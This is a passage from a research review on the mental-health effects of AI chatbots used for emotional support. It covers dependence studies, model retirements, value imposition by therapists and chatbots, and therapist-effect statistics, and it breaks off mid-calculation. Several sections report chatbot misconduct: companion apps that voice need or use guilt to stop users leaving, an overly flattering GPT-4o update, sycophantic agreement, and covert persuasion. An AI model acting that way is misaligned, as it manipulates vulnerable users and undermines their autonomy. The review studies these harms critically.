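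### Experiments with chatbots

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic (personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything they liked) and a format (text, a neutral voice, or an expressive voice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

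Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others, and had more dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The conditions they were assigned to made no significant difference to any of these outcomes.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether daily conversations with one make people more dependent than no conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers only those who kept up the daily conversations and completed the surveys. It leaves out anyone who stopped because the conversations bored or upset them.

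An early summary, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. The revised paper found no significant effects of this kind. The summary also reported worse outcomes among people who saw the chatbot as a friend, but noted that the trial could not establish cause and effect for such personal factors.

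The researchers had also asked the same 981 people whether they would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Open-ended | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
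| Impersonal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

Since the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that a month of personal conversations makes people more willing to confide in AI. However, the groups already differed before the trial began, by more than chance would easily explain. Uneven dropout may be responsible, and the researchers adjusted for people's initial preference. The answers are also only stated preferences, and most people would still choose a human. A preference for AI resembles the "lack of perceived alternatives" in the Dutch questionnaire, though it is not yet dependence.

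Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then paired them with one or the other at random for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose it again.

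Their figures support a somewhat different reading. Of the 529 people who talked to the AI, 68% had preferred it beforehand, and the conversation barely changed that share. Among the 415 who talked to a human, the share who preferred AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people who came to prefer a human after talking to one. They found the stranger less judgemental than they had expected. If this holds outside the laboratory, a chatbot could increase dependence mainly by keeping people from the conversations that would have corrected their fear of being judged. The human listeners were untrained strangers, though, and people might choose differently if the alternative were a friend or a therapist.

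### Following users for a year

Longer studies can show whether heavy use comes before a person's difficulties or after them. The survey of adolescents mentioned earlier, in which distress predicted later dependence but not the reverse, suggests distress comes first. Diel and colleagues add that a wish to escape problems seemed to account for the link. A depressed teenager may turn to a chatbot for the same reason others turn to games or drink. The habit may still harm her by keeping her from dealing with whatever she is escaping.

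In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive users tended to remain so. They also came to use the chatbots more for company and to tell the chatbots more about themselves. But a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using the service.

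People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots after a year spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. The effect is tiny, however. Someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through reduced time with others. The same survey measured current engagement, time with others and later well-being, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Even with such a small average effect, a few users could have withdrawn almost completely.

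*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) measures problematic use, which it defines as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. This is closer to the definition of dependence given here. In a 2024 experiment, one group spent at least ten minutes a day for five weeks on social and emotional conversations with a chatbot, while another carried on as usual. Self-reported dependence did not rise measurably in either group. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants took part again, and the two groups showed no clear difference in problematic use. The group told to have emotional conversations was slightly lonelier, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

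Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had said a year earlier that they used AI for company or escape tended to score higher. According to Suh and colleagues, what people used AI for mattered more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between wanting company and later problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22% in a separate calculation.

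This finding is plausible, but the measures partly overlap. Suh and colleagues took most of their items from a questionnaire that counts turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score somewhat higher even if they come to no harm. The participants who dropped out were more impulsive and more often had a mental health condition, so the study may have lost some of the people most at risk.

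Estimates of how common dependence on chatbots is differ widely, and much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires used. Diel and colleagues describe a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, whereas OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires from scales for internet or smartphone addiction. Some mix emotional reliance with practical reliance, so a programmer who would struggle to work without a chatbot may count as dependent. Others measure strong attachment but not whether it does harm.

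Current evidence suggests that a few minutes of emotional conversation a day doesn't make most adults dependent within a month or so. Much less is known about people who are already isolated or ill and talk for hours. Researchers could not ethically assign them to do this for a year, and they are the participants most likely to drop out of a study.

### What limits dependence on a therapist

Some limits of therapy probably help to prevent dependence, though nobody designed them for that purpose. A client who pays for each session has a regular reason to ask whether she still needs therapy. If she sees her therapist for one hour a week, she has to manage the rest of the week on her own or with other people, and she learns that she can. Therapists also get tired, and one who notices that he is bored of hearing about the same quarrel may ask why nothing has changed.

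Many users are drawn to chatbots mainly because they cost little or nothing, are available all week and never lose patience. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people valued constant availability and the feeling that they were not burdening anyone. Someone who is ashamed to wake a friend at three in the morning may get relief from a chatbot. But if she turns to it every night, she may never find out that her friend wouldn't have minded, or that she would have fallen asleep anyway.

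The limits on therapy are also fairly crude. Cost stops many people from starting, and a service that allows six sessions will discharge some clients who need twenty. It would be wrong to treat every restriction on a therapist's time as a safeguard that chatbots ought to copy. (Time limits and planned endings are possible as features of a chatbot, and come up again with other safeguards.)

Some companion chatbots act as if they need the user. Diel and colleagues describe an analysis of forum posts about Replika, a companion app, in which the chatbot's expressions of need seemed to encourage dependence. A user who feels responsible for a chatbot's happiness may find it hard to leave, as people do in unhealthy relationships. A therapist who told a client "I would be lonely without you" would be breaking a basic rule of the profession.

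Therapists in private practice have a financial interest in keeping their clients, but professional rules restrain it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, for instance, requires psychologists to end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it or isn't benefiting. A therapist with a waiting list also loses little income when a client leaves.

A chatbot company's incentives depend on how it earns money. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long she talks, and longer conversations raise the company's computing costs. The company wants her to renew, but she might do so because the chatbot helps her or because she can't manage without it. A service funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. In either case, dependence could grow without anyone intending it. If a company compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that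 brings more people back the next day, it may end up choosing a version that makes users dependent.

Some companion apps discourage users from ending a conversation. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with something likely to hold the user back, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. Companion apps sell company, however, so general-purpose chatbots may behave differently.

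### When a chatbot is withdrawn or changed

Someone who relies on a chatbot also relies on the company that runs it. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users had talked to for over a year. Some of them protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

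Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 such events that occurred on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026, including shutdowns, new restrictions and changes to a chatbot's behaviour. They used software to look for signs of distress in Reddit posts before and after each event. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. The rise tended to be larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users less help with the transition, such as a way to save their conversations or temporary access to the old version.

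The study probably exaggerates how much distress a typical change causes. Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or cut users off from their companion altogether. Upset users also have more reason to post, so distress on a forum can rise even if the average user feels no worse. Comparisons between events are more informative because these problems affect every event to some degree.

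Smaller studies describe how users experience the loss. Do and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, compared the closure to a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users felt that their companion had become a different person, even though they could still talk to it. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed. Some of the young people who lost access found it very distressing. The company may have been right to restrict access, but taking a chatbot away from someone dependent on it carries its own risks, even when the aim is to protect them.

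Therapists fall ill, retire and die, so many professional bodies expect them to name a colleague who would contact their clients and help them find someone else. Therapists who know they are leaving usually tell their clients months ahead. Warnings seem to help with chatbots as well. In an experiment that Do and colleagues describe, people who were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended felt less loss than those whose conversation stopped suddenly, and the difference was greatest among the most attached participants.

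Keeping an old model available indefinitely would avoid the loss, but may not be good for the people who rely on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, so part of what users later missed may have been sycophancy. A company retiring a model could set a date well in advance, talk about it with users, and use the remaining time to help them find other support, roughly as a therapist does with a client who has come to rely on her too much.

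## Value imposition

Value imposition means moving a client towards the counsellor's own view of how to live without the client's informed agreement. It can happen to clients who recover and manage well on their own afterwards, so neither a symptom questionnaire nor a measure of dependence will detect it. Suppose a man sees a therapist about insomnia. The therapist privately thinks that ambition makes people miserable, and she becomes a little warmer whenever he complains about work. A year later he sleeps well and has turned down a promotion he used to want. The decision may suit him, but he never asked her to change his ambitions and may not realise that she influenced them.

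### What counts as imposition

Persuasion isn't imposition if the client has asked for it. A woman who wants to stop drinking may tell her therapist to argue with her whenever she makes excuses. The therapist can then argue hard, because the client chose the goal.

Therapy also can't avoid having some values of its own. Treatment for agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to escape, assumes that going out is better than staying in. One could sum up much of CBT as "avoid less, live more". Therapists largely agree on values of this kind. When Jay Jensen and Allen Bergin surveyed 425 American therapists in 1988, most thought that taking responsibility for oneself and being able to express feelings were good for mental health, but they agreed much less about religion.

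A health value needs little justification when the client has come for help with the problem it concerns. It needs more the further it extends beyond the symptom into the rest of her life, partly because the same values may not be healthy everywhere. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, a 2024 study of chatbots, mentions research in which people who valued power more also worried more in a Nepali sample but not in a German one.

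A therapist may also disagree with a client without imposing her view. If she thinks he is being unfair to his brother, she can tell him so, give her reasons, and add that another sensible person might see it differently. He can argue back or ignore her. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an American professional body, likewise distinguishes between having values and imposing them on a client. It recommends that therapists consult colleagues when a conviction is too strong to keep out of their professional decisions.

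So whether something is imposition depends on what the client knows and whether she can easily refuse. In the earlier example of a depressed woman who learns to stand up to her husband, the sessions could be good treatment if she and her therapist had agreed that assertiveness was an aim, or imposition if the therapist's ideas about marriage had set the direction without either of them mentioning it.

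### Do clients take on their therapists' values?

David Rosenthal published the first well-known study of whether patients adopt their therapists' values in 1955. He gave 12 patients and their therapists a questionnaire about sex, aggression and authority, and tested the patients again after treatment. Patients whom raters judged to have improved had moved towards their own therapist's answers, while the others tended to move away.

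Twelve patients is a tiny sample, but later studies often found the same pattern, which researchers call value convergence. (Alan Tjeltveit suggested in 1986 that "value conversion" would be a better name, since mostly the client's values change.) Larry Beutler, who reviewed this research several times, concluded that convergence was common and tended to be greatest when client and therapist began with very different values. The second finding may be partly a statistical artefact. Answers vary from day to day, and a client whose first score happens to fall unusually far from her therapist's will probably score closer the second time, even if her values have not changed.

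A more serious problem with the link between convergence and improvement is that, in many studies, therapists decided which clients had improved. A therapist who believes that adults owe their parents very little may sincerely see clients who come to agree as more mature, and rate them higher than clients who recovered equally well but disagree. In 1967 Joan Welkowitz and colleagues found that patients whom therapists rated as improved had values closer to the therapists' own. Timothy Kelly reviewed the research in 1990 and found that convergence went with improvement mainly when therapists did the rating, and much less when the ratings came from clients or standardised measures.

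Recovery can also bring a client's values closer to her therapist's without influence from the therapist. Depressed people often stop caring about friends, work and new experiences. Most therapists presumably do care about them, so a client who recovers for any reason will come to resemble her therapist. Researchers can partly allow for this by checking whether clients resemble their own therapist more than they resemble other therapists at the same clinic. Welkowitz and colleagues found that they did, though clients may also stay longer with a therapist who thinks as they do.

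These studies provide reasonable evidence that clients' values shift during therapy, often towards the therapist's, but only weak evidence that adopting the therapist's values helps anyone recover. They did not establish whether the clients had agreed to the change, so they can't show how much of it was imposition.

### Bergin and the dispute over religion

Allen Bergin, whose 1966 review had suggested that therapy makes some clients worse, argued in *Psychotherapy and Religious Values* (1980) that his profession as a whole favoured values many clients did not share. In his view, its leading schools assumed a world without God and put self-expression and personal fulfilment first, whereas these clients gave priority to obedience to God, self-control and sacrifice for their families. On Bergin's account, a client who disliked one therapist's outlook would probably find the same outlook in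 the next.

Albert Ellis, an atheist and one of the founders of cognitive therapy, replied that devout and dogmatic belief tended to go with emotional disturbance. If that were true, weakening a client's religious belief might count as treatment. Bergin tested the claim in 1983 by pooling 24 studies of religion and mental health. The average correlation between the two was slightly positive, about 0.09, with some individual results positive and others negative. This counts against Ellis's general claim, but a therapist can infer almost nothing from so small a correlation about a particular client, whose faith may sustain her or be the main source of her guilt.

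A survey that Bergin and Jensen published in 1990 found the gap that had worried Bergin. About a third of clinical psychologists said they based their whole approach to life on their religion, compared with 72% of the American public. In *Naturalism, Theism, and the Risks of Professional Values Imposition in Psychotherapy*, Reber (2020) discusses how therapists may impose their profession's values on religious clients, and adds that the usual ways of bringing religion into therapy also have problems.

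### Attempts to change sexual orientation

For much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists classified homosexuality as an illness. Some tried to cure it with talk therapy, and others used electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973, but some therapists and religious groups have kept trying to change people's orientation. These attempts are the clearest case of harm from value imposition, because practitioners presented a moral judgement as a diagnosis and then treated people for it.

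*A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed efforts to change sexual orientation. The task force judged that these efforts were unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction and reported that some people had suffered harm. It also found no recent study good enough to settle how effective or safe the efforts were.

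Most of the evidence of harm comes from surveys that ask people about their past. *Conversion practice recall and mental health symptoms* (2024) is one of the larger ones. According to Scimex's *Conversion therapy targeting both sexuality and gender identity*, it covered 4,426 LGBTQ+ adults in the United States, and those who recalled conversion practices were more likely to have symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and suicidal thoughts or attempts. In another American survey, by John Blosnich and colleagues, people who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having had suicidal thoughts.

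The order of events matters because someone may have been suicidal before the change efforts began and sought them out in desperation. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, reanalysed Blosnich's data to account for this and concluded that the efforts had not led to later behavioural harm. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary on that article, replied that his handling of timing and other possible causes was flawed. People's recollections of events from decades ago are unlikely to settle whether the efforts caused harm.

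Lefevor and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following people over time. They also formed a research team with opposing views on the subject. They surveyed current and former Latter-day Saints (Mormons) from sexual minorities in 2022 and again in 2024. About 14% were trying to change their sexuality in 2022 or had recently stopped. Two years later, these people reported no more change in their attractions than the others did.

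They were also more depressed, though the reason is unclear. In 2022 they averaged 9.7 points on the PHQ-9 against 6.9 for the others, and in 2024 they averaged 7.8 against 5.9. The gap narrowed somewhat between the surveys, which doesn't suggest that the efforts were making people steadily worse. A combined test of depression, suicidality, wellbeing and general health found no clear difference in 2024. The researchers asked about any effort to change, including prayer and self-control, so the results are only indirect evidence about therapists. Only 57% of the original participants took part in the second survey.

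Like debriefing, these practices have no demonstrated benefit and some credible signs of harm, which is reason enough not to offer them even without an exact estimate of the harm. Consent is a harder problem, because many clients have sincerely asked for the treatment. A man who has heard all his life that his feelings are a sickness may beg for a cure. His consent isn't informed unless his therapist tells him that his feelings are not an illness and that attempts to change them very rarely succeed.

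Consent also came up in a case that the US Supreme Court decided in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's law against conversion therapy for minors (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). She said she only helped young clients with their own stated aims, which sometimes included reducing unwanted attractions. The justices held by eight votes to one that, as applied to talk therapy, the law restricts speech based on viewpoint and must pass the strictest constitutional test. Justice Elena Kagan added that a law against therapy that affirms a young person's orientation would raise the same problem. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that states must be able to hold therapists to a standard of care. The ruling doesn't make conversion therapy any safer, and it may leave American clients more dependent on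 professional bodies for protection.

### Neutrality, disclosure and matching

Therapists have mostly proposed three ways to avoid imposing their values. They can try to keep their values out of therapy, tell clients what those values are, or work with clients who already share them.

The ideal of therapist neutrality goes back to Freud, who wanted psychoanalysis to be a science. It discourages therapists from preaching, but nobody can achieve it completely. In *An Examination of the Role of Values in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, Dragan (1974) argued that values influence which theory a counsellor chooses, which goals she suggests and what she accepts as improvement. Even Carl Rogers, who tried harder than most to let clients lead, seems to have steered them. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers' long and successful cases and found that Rogers responded with more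 warmth and empathy to some kinds of client statement than to others. Most of the kinds he favoured became more common as the therapy went on. This was only one case, but it shows how a therapist can influence a client without giving advice.

Therapists have values, and disclosing them lets the client allow for them. A therapist might mention in the first session that she is religious, or that she tends to favour independence over family duty. Disclosure helps most with values she knows she has. A client in distress may treat the disclosure as a recommendation from an expert.

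Some evidence supports matching clients and therapists by their values. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, reports that good outcomes are associated with similar but not identical values. In a 1992 study of 36 client-therapist pairs, Kelly and Hans Strupp similarly found that clients did best when their values were moderately similar to their therapist's. Therapists may never think to question a client's assumptions if they share all of them, but may not understand the client if they share none.

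A therapist may not need to share a client's values to work within them. In a 1992 trial with 59 depressed Christians, Rebecca Propst and colleagues compared ordinary CBT, a version that used religious arguments and images, pastoral counselling and a waiting list. The religious version did particularly well when non-religious therapists delivered it. The groups were small, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a therapist can learn what a client cares about and use it. A chatbot could in principle do the same for almost any tradition.

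### Do a chatbot's replies carry values?

People who worry about value imposition by AI usually argue that a chatbot's replies carry values, that people act on its advice, and that the same values reach everyone who asks. Their argument also requires that the advice change what clients care about, or at least commit them to important decisions they would not otherwise have made, but they often leave this step out.

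The first premise is well supported. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* gave four chatbots a values questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Compared with people from dozens of countries, the chatbots put more weight on universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction, and less on achievement, power and security. Their value profiles also predicted how they would resolve mental health dilemmas in which two values conflicted.

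The slant is partly cultural. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, who tend to stress individual choice and self-expression. The slant probably comes from the training text and the people who rate the models' replies.

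These results come from older models and from questionnaires rather than conversations. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's answers to a political questionnaire can change considerably when it can reply freely instead of having to pick an option. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, used a model to look for values in about 300,000 real conversations with Claude. When people asked about relationships, Claude particularly stressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Most therapists would approve of both, but a person who thinks of marriage as a union of two families might find it strange to start with "boundaries".

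### Do people act on the advice?

The best evidence on the second premise comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

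The three-quarters who reported following the chatbot's advice may not all have changed what they did because of it. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following its advice, which would have been about their hobbies, so people will often try a suggestion from a friendly conversation on almost any subject. Some of the advice was probably what people already meant to do, and participants could easily have said yes to please the researchers. The trial also had no comparison group with human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a friend's.

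More worryingly, participants were about as likely to follow advice with large or hard-to-reverse consequences as they were to follow minor suggestions. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the chatbot had far less information than it would have after months of conversations.

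Younger people, experienced chatbot users and religious believers were more likely than others to follow the advice. If chatbots lean towards individual choice, some of the people most inclined to follow their advice, such as believers, may also be those whose values differ most from it. The trial did not test this.

The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over casual conversation. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. Around 6 to 8% of participants got clearly worse on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire, with similar rates in every group. Luettgau and colleagues can't rule out harm from longer use, because they studied only one conversation per person and a filter removed the few replies that looked harmful. But the results weaken an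 obvious defence of influential chatbots, that people benefit from taking their advice.

People may follow AI advice because it often seems good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare human and AI replies without knowing who had written them. These raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones. They judged whether each reply was clear, warm, effective and tailored to the person who had posted, but were not asked whether it served that person's values.

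### Influence that people notice and influence they don't

Someone can follow advice for a week without changing her values. Studies of persuasion are a better guide to lasting influence, though most are about politics.

The most reassuring result comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. Other experiments have also found large effects from open argument. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average,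 and the drop was still there two months later.

If so, a slight slant in a chatbot's replies has little effect on people who already have a view. But counselling may be different, because a client may discuss her marriage every evening, whereas an economic policy might come up only now and then. She is also asking for guidance because she is undecided. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted their judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it, though this can't have been true of all of them.

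Open persuasion is less of a threat to a client's freedom because she can see the argument and reject it, but only if she recognises it as an argument about values. If a chatbot tells her that a healthy adult puts her own needs first, it is openly recommending something, but she may take it as a fact about health. The old diagnosis of homosexuality also presented a value judgement as a medical fact, though the stakes of a chatbot's advice are usually much lower. How far chatbots' ordinary advice changes people's values is still unknown. Researchers could find out by repeating Rosenthal's study with a chatbot as the therapist and a control group that talks about hobbies.

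### Does everyone get the same values?

People who use the same model don't all get the same advice. Krügel and colleagues chose their dilemma partly because ChatGPT gave different answers when they asked it more than once. Users can also ask for a different outlook. When Tao and colleagues told the more recent models to answer like a person from a particular country, the models' answers moved closer to the answers people there give in 71 to 81% of cases. An agreeable chatbot also tends to adopt its user's values. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

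The third premise is therefore only partly true. A user who states her values clearly will often get them back. One who does not is more likely to get the model's default, and she may also be the easiest to influence. Few people in distress think to tell a chatbot which country's view of family life it should adopt. (What follows statistically when millions of clients share one counsellor's errors is a subject for the next section.)

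### How curing sycophancy can make imposition worse

Suppose a 27-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her parents oppose her marriage because her fiancé belongs to another religion. They will not come to the wedding, and she asks whether she should defy them. One way to test the chatbot for value imposition is to send it the same facts twice, once from a woman inclined to go ahead and once from a woman inclined to give way.

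| Type of reply | If she is inclined to marry him | If she is inclined to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Praises her courage and assures her that her parents will come round | Praises her loyalty and assures her that she will meet someone else |
| Directive | Tells her that it is her life and she should go ahead | Tells her the same, and puts her doubts down to fear of her parents |
| Value-exploring | Asks what it would be like to marry without her parents there, and what she has tried with them so far | Asks what it would be like to lose him, and whether giving way would really mend things with her parents |

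The sycophantic chatbot gives the two women opposite advice on the same facts, and both become more certain without learning anything. Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), with about 1,600 people, suggest that this can do damage. Participants who discussed a conflict with an agreeable chatbot felt more sure that they were right, and were less willing to make up with the other person, than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. This isn't quite value imposition, because the chatbot pushes people further in a direction they had already chosen.

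The directive chatbot gives consistent advice, but bases it on its own values. The same would be true of a chatbot that told both women to put their families first. Either might give its advice kindly and with good reasons, but would still be treating a question on which reasonable people differ as though it had one answer.

The value-exploring chatbot helps her find out what she cares about and what she would lose with each choice. It can still be firm about facts. If she thinks her parents can legally stop the wedding, the chatbot should tell her that in most countries they can't. If they have threatened to hurt her or lock her in, it should stop exploring and help her get to safety, since safety is a health value few people would dispute. Even its questions are not perfectly neutral. Asking five questions about her happiness and one about her parents hints that her happiness matters more,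 and warmth towards some of her answers could steer her as Rogers seems to have steered his client.

Some developers have moved in this direction. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than simply answer them. Users may not like this much, since many come for quick advice. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many of whom would rather discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that acted like a friend than one that acted like a coach.

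A developer who wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic has to train it to disagree sometimes, which requires a standard for when it should. The truth is the standard for factual questions, but there is no agreed answer on whether to defy one's parents, so the standard there will probably come from the people who rate the replies or write the developer's guidelines. In part of Cheng's study, the researchers measured sycophancy using posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong in a quarrel. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the chatbot sided with a writer whom readers had condemned. The forum's verdicts are sensible enough for many quarrels, but a chatbot trained to match them would also learn what mostly English-speaking Reddit users think children owe their parents.

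Suppose 60 out of 100 women in this position are inclined to marry and 40 to give way. A sycophantic chatbot leaves that split unchanged. Its developer then trains it to stop agreeing with everyone, and it starts telling all of them to marry. If a quarter of the 40 follow that advice, the split becomes 70 to 30, and ten women have made one of the largest decisions of their lives on the chatbot's values. A test that only counts how often the chatbot agrees with the user would record an improvement. To detect the imposition, the developer would also have to check whether the chatbot pushes women with opposite inclinations towards the same choice.

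## What changes when one counsellor serves millions

Critics of AI counselling often say that its scale makes it dangerous. They can mean quite different things by this:

- More clients means more people harmed, even if the rate of harm stays the same.
- When one counsellor serves everyone, the total harm is harder to predict, because it depends on how good that one counsellor is.
- Scale itself raises the rate of harm, so each client would be safer if the same counsellor had fewer clients.

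If 5% of clients deteriorate, a service with 10 million clients will have 500,000 who do. But a large count doesn't make a service harmful. At the rates found in the trials of self-guided internet programmes, 580,000 of 10 million users would get worse, compared with 910,000 if they hadn't used the programme. The count is useful for planning care for the people who get worse, but not for deciding whether the service should exist.

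Whether a shared counsellor makes the total less predictable depends on how much counsellors differ.

### How much therapists differ

The therapist effect is the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that is due to which therapist they saw. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, estimated it from the records of 4,034 depressed clients who saw 61 therapists in an English NHS service. They measured each client's improvement on the PHQ-9 and allowed for differences between clients, such as how ill they were at the start and whether they had a job. The remaining variance was 36.758, of which 2.117 lay between therapists:

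therapist effect = 2.117 ÷ 36.758 = 5.8%.

The variance between therapists, 2.117, is in squared points. Its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, nearly twice the difference between CBT and counselling in the same data (0.8 points). Eight therapists did clearly better than average and ten clearly worse. On average, 64% of the better therapists' clients recovered, compared with 26% of the worse therapists' clients. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked out these therapists by their results and some will have been lucky or unlucky.

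Therapists also seem to differ in how many of their clients get worse. *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration* (Saxon, Barkham and colleagues, 2016) covers 6,405 clients who completed therapy with 85 therapists in the UK. Only 1.0% had reliably deteriorated, too few for the statistical model to work, so the researchers counted anyone who had worsened by more than one point on a 0-to-40 distress questionnaire. On this looser measure, the therapist effect was 10.1% (interval 4.9% to 17.8%).

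The share of clients who got worse ranged from 0 to 15.4% across therapists, but luck must explain part of that range. With about 75 clients each, equally good therapists would typically differ by two or three percentage points. Four therapists had rates significantly worse than average, at 12 to 15%, though chance alone might produce about two such results among 85 therapists. The study also leaves out the third of clients who dropped out, because they never filled in a final questionnaire. Some therapists lost almost no clients and one lost 73%, so the missing scores could change these results.

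*Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller therapist effect on symptoms, 2.1%, among 68 Dutch therapists who offered a short treatment. The service assigned clients to whichever therapist was free, which made the comparison fairer, but over a third of the scores needed to measure change were missing. The paper also cites a review in which estimates ranged from 0.2% to 30%. The 5.8% figure is a reasonable but imprecise middle value.

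### From many therapists to one

A simple model shows why these differences matter more when everyone shares a counsellor:

y = μ + u + e

Here y is a client's improvement, μ is the average improvement across all clients, u is how much better or worse this therapist's clients do than average, and e covers everything else, such as a new job or a bereavement. In the NHS service, μ was about 7.8 points, the standard deviation of u was 1.5 and that of e was 5.9, so for any one client e matters much more than u.

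The reverse is true for a whole population. Suppose 10 million people need counselling and each therapist sees 50 of them, which takes 200,000 therapists. The differences between good and bad therapists largely cancel out, as does the clients' luck, and the average of u will typically be within 1.5 ÷ √200,000, or about 0.003 points, of zero. If one counsellor sees all 10 million, the clients' luck still cancels out, but they all get the same u, so the average outcome for the whole population is uncertain by 1.5 points.

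The same model gives rates of deterioration. Suppose that 5% of clients deteriorate overall, a round figure within the range of earlier estimates, and that therapists account for 5.8% of the variance. Put improvement on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it follows a bell curve, the worst 5% of clients score below −1.645. On this scale the standard deviation of u is √0.058 = 0.241, and that of e is √0.942 = 0.971. A therapist who is one standard deviation worse than average lowers all her clients' scores by 0.241, so

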